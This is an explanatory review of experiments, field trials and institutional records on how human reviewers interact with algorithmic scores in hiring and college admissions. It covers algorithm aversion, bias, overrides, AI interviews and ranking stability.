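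The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much weaker reliance among professionals who had money at stake. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people. Those in the hiring task had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, and those in the lending task had decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

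A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. It favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told each group which kind of model it had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination.

The professionals mostly ignored both models. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. This is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

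The generic model still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair model did not remove the existing nationality bias. A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction, because small shifts add up over thousands of decisions while the reviewers' other departures from the advice largely cancel out.

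The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, to the same extent with either model or with no model. Human review therefore added the reviewers' biases to the machine's without correcting the machine's. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the machine.

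Whether reviewers adopt a machine's bias can depend on the model. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the word-count model recognised male surgeons 16 percentage points more often than female ones. Workers who used it showed the same gap, compared with 6 points without advice. But workers who used the neural network showed no significant gender gap in any occupation, even for paralegals, where the network itself favoured women by 11 points. An employer therefore can't predict the bias of the combined process by auditing the software alone.

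### The limits of an experimental task

In these hiring experiments, the reviewers could get little information that the machine lacked. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to facts that the professionals could also see. The reviewers could not interview candidates, set exercises or call former employers, so the results apply much more to a recruiter skimming ranked files than to an interviewer. In the hiring game run by McLaughlin and Spiess, however, players had information that the algorithm lacked, and their overrides were usually right.

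The researchers also decided what counted as a good candidate. Dell'Acqua used a score on a maths test, and the European experiment used the number of sums completed or the amount of money repaid. A recruiter who values something else would appear to make mistakes. When given no advice, more than a third of the French recruiters preferred the résumé the researchers considered weaker, and some may have had good reasons.

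Low stakes are another problem. Participants could earn a bonus of at most $20, and none would ever work with the people they chose. In about 15% of the trials run by Wilson and colleagues, participants picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were barely reading. The researchers excluded those trials. Reviewers with more at stake might read more carefully, but they might also follow the machine more closely to avoid blame for a bad hire.

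### Judging before seeing the rank

One possible remedy is to make reviewers form an opinion before they see the machine's. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested the order of information with 312 people who made numerical estimates. Some saw a potentially misleading number, the anchor, before the relevant information and others saw it afterwards. Estimates covered on average 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first and 68% when it came second, so showing the anchor later reduced its effect, but much of the effect remained.

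*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect with AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries influenced people's ratings more when they appeared before customer reviews than after them, while the customer reviews had the same influence in either position. Neither experiment involved hiring, but both suggest that a recruiter should read the files before opening the ranking.

An employer could also record the recruiter's score before revealing the machine's, then combine the two with a formula. This keeps the recruiter's judgement independent, unlike showing the machine's score as advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* offers some support from medicine. It describes a study of more than 2,100 realistic cases in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either doctors or AI systems alone, because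 the two made different kinds of errors. Recruiters and hiring software might share more of their errors, especially if the software was trained on recruiters' past decisions.

Wilson and colleagues had half their participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, but the evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded of stereotypes.

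### Hiding the order and showing uncertainty

Hiding the order of a shortlist would remove one source of anchoring, though reviewers would still know that the machine had approved everyone on the list. The basic shortlist model assumes that the employer hides the order. None of the five hiring experiments compared ordered and unordered shortlists, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The five experiments also did not show reviewers how uncertain the machine was about each candidate. Dell'Acqua came closest by telling recruiters how accurate their AI was overall and, for the two less accurate AIs, that its mistakes involved close calls. Recruiters followed the more accurate AIs more often. But those with the 85% AI still overturned more correct recommendations than wrong ones, so they could not tell from a general warning which recommendations to doubt. Withholding advice in some cases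 may work better, as it did in McLaughlin and Spiess's game.

### Explanations, practice and separate tasks

Explanations have had mixed results. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI helped people more in experiments where it explained its advice. But the European professionals saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and still gave up earnings by ignoring the advice. The researchers behind another experiment wrote in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Practice alone is therefore unlikely to be enough. People may also need prompt, accurate feedback on outcomes, which is hard to provide when a hire's performance becomes clear only after a year.

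Dividing the work looks more promising. *AutoAnalysis* found that experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task were more likely to show the combination outperforming either alone. In hiring, this could mean that software scores the résumés while people conduct and grade interviews, instead of both judging the same résumé. But the comparison is between separate experiments, and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

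### Holding reviewers accountable

Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem in the studies by Dell'Acqua and by Gaudeul and colleagues. Almog (2025) reports in *Barriers to AI Adoption* that monitoring how people use the machine can even make matters worse. He hired 450 American freelancers to label images, so the result may not carry over fully to judging people. Each worker labelled an image, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change the answer. An HR specialist would later evaluate the workers, and the best could return at double the pay.

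The evaluator saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers who knew that their switching was visible switched less often (26.2% of cases versus 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch.

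All the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same kind of AI help. They still worried about being seen to rely on the AI, mainly because they thought it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Telling them that the evaluator already knew about their good work records made no difference. An employer that counts overrides to check whether its recruiters are thinking for themselves could therefore encourage them to reject good recommendations.

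The workers' fears had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, with their pay depending only on their eventual partner's accuracy. On average, they marked each other down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer.

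## Randomised trials and company records in hiring

Participants in the experiments on reviewers had little at stake, and they usually had the same information as the machine. Field trials and company records involve real vacancies, and in some cases people learn things that were not in the software's data.

The case for letting a machine rank and a person choose assumes that machines improve the shortlist and that humans improve the final choice. An employer can test the first claim by drawing up two shortlists in different ways and having the same people interview everyone on both, without knowing which list each candidate came from. To test the second, it would have to keep the shortlist the same, let a person choose in some cases and hire by score in others, and compare how well the hires worked out. Several trials resemble the first design, but none of those described below follows the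 second.

### Better shortlists from the same résumés

An early trial, Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), tested software trained on a firm's past decisions about white-collar applicants. Applicants the software rated highly were randomly assigned either to go straight to an interview or to face a human résumé screener first. Staff interviewed both groups and decided whom to hire. The software's candidates were about 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer, and were more productive once hired. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) notes that the software also raised interview rates for nontraditional candidates.

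Li and colleagues, whose study of a Fortune 500 firm appeared in its final form in 2025, reached a similar result by estimating from past records how their algorithms' picks would have done. Their optimistic model, which favours unfamiliar applicants, belongs to a family of methods called *upper confidence bound* algorithms. It ranks applicants by

estimated chance of being hired + α × √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

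Here x is the applicant's record written as a list of numbers, and V summarises the records of everyone the firm has interviewed so far. The square root is large when few past interviewees had a similar record. The constant α sets how much that unfamiliarity counts.

If applicants fall into separate groups, the formula's second term simplifies to α/√n, where n is the number of people the firm has already interviewed from the applicant's group. Suppose α is 0.5. The firm has interviewed 400 people from group A and hired 12% of them, and has interviewed 25 from group B and hired 8%. Group A scores 0.12 + 0.025 = 0.145, and group B scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, so the next interview goes to someone from group B. If the firm still hires only 8% of group B after 400 interviews, group B's score drops to 0.105, below group A's. If the rate turns out to be 15%, group B stays ahead, and the firm has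 found good applicants it would otherwise have missed.

The algorithm learns only from the people the firm hires, so if hiring managers reject good applicants from group B out of prejudice, it will rate group B as weak.

### AI interviews as a source of new information

Cowgill's and Li's algorithms worked with information that recruiters already had. Software can now also interview every applicant, which gives recruiters new information. Aka and colleagues tested this in two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that two of the four authors are affiliated with. Its AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and sets a short coding task for technical jobs. The recruiter then receives a report that grades each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior".

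The first experiment varied only what recruiters could see. It covered 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs who had completed the AI interview. Each was randomly assigned either to a recruiter who saw the résumé and a keyword-based match score or to one who also saw the interview report. The recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted applicants without seeing the reports or knowing which group anyone came from.

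About 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the report passed that final interview, compared with 29% of the others. Only 140 people reached this stage, so the estimated gain of 17.5 percentage points is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 34 points. Recruiters with the report chose people with lower match scores but better interview grades. Skilled candidates passed at about the same rate, near 54%, whether or not the recruiter who picked them had the report. The report therefore seems to have worked by increasing the number of skilled people on the shortlist.

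The second experiment added the AI interview to a live search for a junior front-end developer, which drew 34,493 applicants. About three quarters of them were randomly assigned to the AI interview first, and the rest to ordinary screening. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Of those shortlisted, 19 from the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the other group.

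That is a difference of 20 percentage points, but only seven people. Randomly reshuffling the finalists between the groups produces a gap that large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points and makes chance a less likely explanation. Recruiters also had more applicants to choose from in the AI group. The larger pool accounted for 4.5 points of the gain in one simulation and none in another.

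Motivation may also explain some of the gain. Only a quarter of those invited completed the AI interview, and in practice recruiters ignored the rest. Applicants who completed it and failed were more likely to report a new job five months later than those who never completed it (21% against 16%). Finishing the interview may therefore indicate a serious job search, regardless of the result.

The interviews also exposed claims that a résumé screener would have accepted. About 21% of applicants who completed an interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI graded them "Not Familiar". An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any skill, and was stricter than the AI in every disagreement. In each group, more than 35 people had a perfect match score, enough to fill the shortlist, so match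 scores could not have separated the best applicants.

Aka and colleagues used older records from the platform to find out where the interviews help most. They measured how often a model would rank a random candidate who passed the final interview above a random one who failed. Adding the AI interview raised this from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs. Their experimental results all come from junior technical jobs, so the researchers regard them as close to the most an AI interview can achieve.

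A higher pass rate mainly saves the employer time. At the pass rates in the first experiment, finding ten people who pass would take about 35 final interviews without the report and 22 with it. If the manager's standard stays the same, those ten people won't necessarily be any better. Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview cut recruiters' work in the second experiment from about 160 hours to 82. But applicants spent roughly 4,170 hours being interviewed, or 53 hours for each hour the recruiters saved.

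### The same decision after an AI or a human interview

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) compared AI and human interviewers at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. They randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and a third group could choose between them. Applicants who completed the interview also took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter then decided whether to make an offer.

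The firm received 70,884 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that the main results compare only the 53,660 assigned directly to an AI or a human.

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 87 | 97 | 12% |
| Job starts | 56 | 66 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | 17% |

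The last row is easy to misread. Among people who started work, about 82% in both groups were still employed a month later. AI interviews gave the firm more hires from the same number of applications, but those who started were no more likely to stay a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% improvement in retention among people who accepted an offer and started the job, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

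The extra hires still count in favour of the AI interviews. If recruiters had just lowered their standards, the additional people should have quit sooner or performed worse. They did not quit sooner, at least in the first month, and *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the later revision, reports no decline in the productivity of hired workers. The retention result also surprised the firm's recruiters. In a survey, 48% predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% predicted higher.

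Transcripts suggest one explanation. Recruiters and the AI used the same guide of up to 14 topics, but the AI covered 6.8 on average and the recruiters 5.5, partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant did not meet a requirement. Interviews that covered the guide thoroughly were more likely to lead to an offer. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI's interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine.

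A second explanation concerns how recruiters judged the interviews rather than what the AI asked. Recruiters judged their own interviews after conducting them, but they judged the AI's from a recording and transcript. They gave the AI's interviews higher scores on a three-point scale, entirely because fewer received the lowest score. A recruiter who has just had an awkward conversation might judge the applicant more harshly than a colleague who reads about it later. The trial could have separated the two explanations by having some recruiters judge interviews that others had conducted.

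Recruiters also gave AI interviews less weight than human ones. At sites where applicants came in person, a rise of one standard deviation in the interview score was associated with an increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of an offer after a human interview, but only 7 after an AI interview. They gave the language test slightly more weight after an AI interview. The trial does not show whether this weighting was better.

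### Recruiters and software scoring the same interviews

In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, people judged the answers to questions asked by software. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied how interview answers are judged in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and 1,019 applicants completed a recorded interview with five set questions. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts. Four professional evaluators from a recruitment firm scored the recordings on the same criteria without knowing about the AI.

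A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome rose, in percentage points, when a score was one standard deviation higher. The last two columns hold the other judge's score constant.

| Outcome after a year | AI score | Human score | AI score, human score held constant | Human score, AI score held constant |
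|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Employed, if unemployed before | 7.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 | 7.7 | −4.0 |

Once the researchers knew the AI's score, the human score barely helped them predict who would find a new job, but a score based on the résumé added about five points. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a new source of information helps more than a second opinion on the same material.

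The AI's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. When both scores are in the same model, the gap between them is only borderline significant for the first two outcomes. Both scores were also weak predictors. For finding a new job, the figures imply a validity of about 0.14 for the AI and 0.08 for the evaluators. A new job on LinkedIn is also a rough measure of a candidate's quality, since it depends partly on how hard someone looks for work and what other employers want.

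Some of the AI's success could come from predicting the results of its own use. Most Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so an applicant whom the tool scored highly in this study might also have scored highly when applying elsewhere.

The evaluators' scoring habits may also explain their poor results. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.8 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, which suggests that they formed an early impression and kept to it. Their average scores rose during the day, and the later scores predicted new jobs less well. They also used so few distinct scores that the cutoff for their top 10% of applicants was the same as for their top 25%. People, like software, can therefore have trouble ranking the strongest candidates.

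The AI's developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. It therefore learned from human judgement, like the equations that predict better than the experts they imitate.

### Managers who override the score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) studied managers who made the hiring decisions and could ignore the machine, whereas Avery and colleagues' evaluators only gave scores. It used records from 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Hoffman, Kahn and Li measured the quality of hires by how long they stayed, which matters a great deal in jobs where many people leave within months.

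Introducing the test lengthened hires' average stay in the job by about 15%, which supports the claim that machines improve the shortlist. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, managers who overrode the test hired people who stayed for less time than those the algorithm would have selected. This counts against the claim that humans improve the final choice.

Managers who often overrode the test ended up with worse hires, even when their applicant pools were similar to those of other managers. This suggests that most overrides didn't come from noticing something useful in an applicant. But managers chose how often to override the test, and those who did so more often may have differed in other ways. A manager at an unpleasant workplace, for example, might both struggle to attract applicants the test rated green and lose staff quickly. The researchers adjusted for differences between locations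 and applicant pools, which makes this explanation less likely but can't exclude it.

Among workers whose output the firms recorded, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. This result is an average, and some individual overrides were probably right. An employer could ask managers to record why they overrode the score, then check which reasons are associated with longer stays.

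### Gender balance before and after the human choice

Human choice can change the balance between men and women as well as quality. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined this effect among recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Names, photographs and gender are hidden.

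The study covers 58,765 vacancies. It divides the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted, a measure much like the adverse-impact ratio.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations and searched | 0.854 |

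Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is fairer than either part alone. The evidence for the human correction is fairly strong because it compares different choices for the same vacancies. On vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the software's top candidates, 0.791 for the people recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.876 for those they found in their own searches afterwards.

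The evidence that looking at the list improves a recruiter's own search is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The ratio counts every CV in the database, including those of unqualified people, so a recruiter looking for electricians will contact mostly men even without bias. If recruiters tended to skip the list for male-dominated trades, their unaided searches would look less fair than they were. Randomly hiding the list for some vacancies would show whether looking at it improves recruiters' own searches.

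Human choice had the opposite effect in Avery and colleagues' study. Men made up 59% of the applicants who completed the recorded interview, 63% of the evaluators' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up 30% of the evaluators' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. Whether human reviewers make the outcome more balanced therefore depends on the software and the reviewers. Neither study shows whether the more balanced list contained better workers. Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired, although contacted candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the gender balance was more even.

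### Evidence on the last choice

The table sets out who did what in each study.

| Study | Who ranked or scored | Who chose last | What was randomised | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill | Software or résumé screeners | Interviewers | Who screened the résumé | Interviews passed, productivity |
| Li and colleagues | Software, in simulation | Interviewers | Which recruiter screened the résumé | Offers, mainly |
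| Aka and colleagues | Recruiters, with or without an AI interview | Hiring manager | Access to the report, or the AI interview itself | Final interview passed |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Tests and interview scores | Recruiters | Who conducted the interview | Starts, one-month retention |
| Avery and colleagues | Software and evaluators | Not studied | Interview format | Later jobs on LinkedIn |
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Job test | Managers | Nothing | Time in the job |
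| Kaya and Bogers | Software | Recruiters | Nothing | None, only gender balance |

In the three trials that followed applicants through to a hiring decision, a person made the final choice in both groups, so comparing the groups can't show whether that person's involvement improved or worsened hiring. Li and colleagues' study has the same limitation, because the outcome that the algorithms tried to predict came from the firm's own interviewers.

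The problem is clearest in Aka and colleagues' experiments, which measured success by the hiring manager's verdict. A recruiter who shortlisted an excellent developer was marked wrong if the manager turned that developer down. Aka and colleagues had no data on job performance, and even structured interviews predict it only moderately, so a shortlist that pleases the manager can contain many people who would turn out to be ordinary employees.

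Only Hoffman, Kahn and Li's records provide direct evidence on whether people choose better than the score, and they suggest that frequent overrides made hiring worse. Avery and colleagues' results provide indirect evidence. Their evaluators added little to the software's score, but they heard the same answers the software read and could not ask their own questions. A hiring manager who conducts a careful final interview has more to offer. Kaya and Bogers show that recruiters changed a machine's list considerably, but we can judge whether the changes were an improvement only for gender balance.

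Better evidence is lacking partly because nobody sees how a rejected finalist would have done, a problem known as selective labels. An employer could find out by occasionally hiring the highest-scoring finalist without asking the manager, but few would want to do that for an important job. Existing records might allow a test without such hires. PSG Global Solutions assigned applicants to recruiters by rotation, and some recruiters made offers far more often than others. If the stricter recruiters at a site were turning down the right people, their hires should have stayed longer than the more lenient recruiters' hires. Jabarian and Henkel report the differences in offer rates but do not make this comparison.

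The jobs in these studies also limit what we can learn from them about choosing among strong candidates. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied low-skilled service work, Aka and colleagues' trials filled junior technical posts, and Jabarian and Henkel's applicants sought entry-level jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI in its current form probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. The firm in his trial constantly needed staff, and recruiters could make an offer to anyone they considered good enough, so they rarely had to choose between two good applicants.

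## College admissions: what applicant records show

Selective colleges constantly have to choose between good applicants, because far more applicants could do the work than there are places. Recruiters in the hiring trials rarely faced that choice, so we can learn more from admissions records about how well a ranking or a human reader works among the strongest applicants.

Some colleges use a score to decide which files staff read first. Others have software score part of the application, usually the essays, and add the result to the file. A score can also determine how much attention staff give a file, such as whether a second person reads it. In each case staff still decide whom to admit, but the score can influence the decision.

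### GRADE at the University of Texas

The University of Texas at Austin built an early system, GRADE, because it had too many graduate applications for its usual review. According to *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024), GRADE was trained on earlier admissions decisions and scored new applicants by their predicted chance of admission. Reviewers only had to confirm the very high and very low scores, and they spent most of their time on applicants whose predicted outcomes were uncertain.

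This makes sense if a score separates strong applicants from weak ones but can't order those in between. However, GRADE predicted the committee's decisions, not which applicants would succeed. If earlier committees had wrongly rejected a certain kind of applicant, GRADE would give similar applicants low scores, and reviewers would spend the least time on them.

The university dropped GRADE in 2020. Critics objected that it factored in how elite an applicant's undergraduate institution was, that it could repeat past bias, and that nobody had assessed it for bias. Its creators said it selected purely on academic merit. Measuring how well GRADE predicted the committee's decisions could not have settled the argument.

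### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Two people used to score each essay, but since the 2025–26 cycle one person and one AI model have scored it. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Previously, a third person read it only if the two human scores differed by more than four points. The university says the AI only confirms the human reader's score, and that its staff make all admissions decisions.

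Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout*, reported the university's estimate that this saves at least 8,000 hours. That is about right, since reading the previous year's 57,622 applications once, at four essays each and two minutes per essay, would take about 7,700 hours, or roughly a working week for each of the university's 200 readers. Extra readings when the AI and the human disagree will reduce the saving.

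The AI learned from past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If it learned to predict the score a typical reader would give, it can detect a reader who is unusually harsh or tired. It is much less likely to detect a preference that most readers share, because its score would then match the human reader's.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used essay-scoring software since 2019, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The software grades writing quality from one to four, a scale too coarse to put thousands of strong applicants in order. The university trained it on scores from its strongest evaluators. Officials told the newspaper that the software lets readers concentrate on an essay's content, that readers can override the grade, and that the university doesn't use it to make a first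 cut.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) found that AI systems marking university coursework and exams agreed with human examiners on the broad grade only 35% to 65% of the time. The systems gave too much credit for length, vocabulary and complex sentences. They also undervalued the work that humans marked highest and overvalued some of the weakest. Any imperfect marker would do this to some extent, because the highest human marks are partly the result of generous marking. Similar errors may matter in admissions. At Virginia Tech, if the AI scored a brilliant essay too low, the only result would often be that another person read it, but a college that ranked applicants by the AI's score might never have anyone read that essay.

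Other colleges use AI to prepare files for human readers. North Carolina State University uses it to summarise key data from the application and transcript before a person reads the essay and the whole file, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. Stony Brook University is testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that highlight circumstances such as an illness or a death in the family. These summaries can affect what a hurried reader notices, even though they don't rank applicants.

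At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), applicants who submit research projects discuss them on video with an AI interviewer, and faculty members review the recordings. Unlike the summaries and essay scores, the recordings give reviewers information that wasn't in the written application.

No reliable count exists of how many colleges use such systems. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to find out. The committee wrote that some colleges have said publicly that AI only supplements human review, while reports suggest that some use AI for final decisions or are considering it.

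The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Incorporate Human Judgment* recommends that medical schools use AI as decision support, train administrators in how it works, and involve nontechnical experts at every stage, from defining the problem to designing the screens that reviewers see. Involving these experts early is useful because people who join only at the end can't change what the score measures. But the guidance provides no evidence on whether schools that follow it choose better students.

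### Which applications get read first

Lee and colleagues studied the order in which staff read applications at a highly selective, engineering-focused American university. Staff used to prioritise applications by test scores. After the university made the tests optional, the admissions office began exploring machine-learning scores instead. The university receives many more good applicants than it can admit, and staff add people to the class as they read, so the class can fill up before they reach an equally good applicant. This is the "good-k" problem from the first section, with thousands of places to fill.

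The researchers had 59,833 applications from four admissions cycles. They trained a model on the first three cycles to predict whom the university would admit, then used it to rank the 15,540 applicants in the fourth. Staff would read the top 20% first.

The university had admitted or waitlisted 47% of this top group, compared with 21% of all applicants, so the model did much better than chance. But these figures imply that more than half of the people the university admitted or waitlisted were outside the top group. Staff would have missed those applicants if they had read only the top group's applications.

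The researchers then removed information from the model to see how the top group changed. In the table, "underrepresented" means Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, following the definition used by the Common App, a shared application platform. "Uncontrollable" information includes race, sex, family background and type of school.

| Information used by the model | Underrepresented | Low-income | First in family at college | Admitted or waitlisted |
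|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Everything except intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Everything except race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Nothing uncontrollable | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

Race made a large difference because the model had learned from decisions made when the university could consider it, a practice the US Supreme Court ended in 2023. Removing race from the model cut the share of underrepresented applicants in the top group by 62% but hardly changed the group's academic record. The average test score rose by roughly the equivalent of going from 1480 to 1490 out of 1600 on the SAT.

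Lee and colleagues conclude that leaving out race makes the top group less diverse without making it meaningfully stronger. But their measures of strength are limited. About a third of applicants hadn't submitted test scores, and the university's past decisions reflected the same admissions policy the model had learned. The researchers had no data on how students performed after enrolling. The table shows who would be read first, but they didn't observe admissions under the new rankings, so we can't infer who would get in.

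Still, a large part of the top group changed while its measured quality stayed almost the same. We would expect this if the pool contains many applicants whom these measures can't distinguish.

### How far one applicant's rank can move

A model's ranking also depends on which past applications happened to be in its training data. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of the full model, each on a different random resample of the same data. For each applicant, they calculated the chance that two versions would agree on whether that person belonged in the top 20%:

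1 − 2·M₀·M₁ / (M·(M − 1))

Here M is the number of versions, M₁ is the number that put the applicant in the top group, and M₀ is the number that do not. If 900 of the 1,000 versions put an applicant in the top group, two versions chosen at random agree about that applicant 82% of the time.

The researchers called a result consistent if this figure was at least 95%, which requires about 97.5% of the versions to agree. By this standard, 9% of applicants were consistently in the top group and 60% were consistently outside it. The other 31% were in or out depending on the resample, so more than half of the top group in any one version was there partly by luck.

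Under this strict standard, an applicant whom 95% of the versions put in the top group would still count as inconsistent, so the 31% includes many people whose position was fairly secure. But at every level of agreement the researchers examined, the model was less consistent about applicants it usually ranked in the top group than about the others.

Removing race made the rankings less stable. Only 5% of applicants were then consistently in the top group, and 42% had inconsistent results. The model had lost information that helped it predict past decisions, so more applicants ended up near the cutoff.

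A college could reduce this kind of luck by averaging the scores from many versions, which the researchers suggest exploring. That would make the order more stable, but it wouldn't add information about the applicants, so those with nearly equal averages would still be hard to separate. The college could then read the files near the cutoff in random order, or hold back some places until staff had read all of those files.

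### The Danish secondary quota

Unlike the American data, Danish records include whether students finished their degrees. Applicants in Denmark apply to a specific programme at an institution. Most places go to those with the highest school grades, but programmes fill some through a secondary quota, for which applicants can ask to be considered. Staff, typically faculty members, rank these applicants on criteria that vary by programme and can include essays, CVs, work experience and admission tests.

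Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, compared these human rankings with models that predict who will finish the programme. They trained the models on 376,802 students from 2006 to 2016 and tested them on 47,404 from 2017, of whom 9,003 had got in through the secondary quota.

The main models used only school records and the programme a student had entered. The simplest, a logistic regression, weights each piece of information and turns the total into a probability. The most complex was a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models. It processed a student's transcript as a sequence of grades, each labelled with details such as the course, its level and the type of exam.

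Danish universities were facing a 10% cut in student numbers, so the researchers asked what would have happened if each programme had turned away the lowest-ranked tenth of its students. A good ranking would fill that tenth with students who went on to drop out, so a lower completion rate for that group in the table means a better ranking.

| Who ranked the students | Completion in the lowest tenth, secondary quota | Completion in the lowest tenth, admitted on grades |
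|---|---|---|
| Existing system (staff or average grade) | 64.5% | 55.4% |
| Logistic regression | 58.0% | 45.6% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 57.7% | 45.2% |
| Transformer | 54.8% | 42.2% |

The human rankings contained useful information. Overall, 74% of secondary-quota students finished, compared with 64.5% of those whom staff had ranked lowest. But every model identified future dropouts better than the human rankings did. In the secondary quota, where the cut would have affected 555 students, using the logistic regression instead of the human ranking would have turned away 36 fewer people who went on to graduate. By a rough calculation, that is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

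The models had a clear advantage over the grades and the human rankings only in the lowest fifth of students. Differences among the three were less clear for the other students, which fits the earlier arithmetic on close scores.

### What opting in does to the comparison

Secondary-quota students had an average school grade of 5.8 on the Danish scale, which runs up to 12, compared with 7.6 for students admitted on grades. Yet 74% of the secondary-quota students finished, compared with 67% of the others. At first sight, the higher completion rate looks like a success for human judgement.

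The quota may get good students mainly because of who applies. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier research by Mikkel Gandil and Edwin Leuven, who found that self-selection mattered more than careful human screening. Writing an essay or preparing for a test takes effort, so those who do it are probably more committed to the programme. They are also about a year older on average. The comparison between staff and models therefore applies only to people who chose to be assessed, and the result might be different if staff ranked every applicant.

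Range restriction also puts the human ranking at a disadvantage. Staff rankings had helped determine who got into the secondary quota, so staff had ranked most of the students there highly. The models hadn't selected anyone, so their scores could vary more among the same students. Average grades have the same disadvantage in the main quota. The comparison is still fair for deciding which admitted students a smaller intake should leave out, but it doesn't show whether staff or models would rank the full applicant pool better, including those who were turned away.

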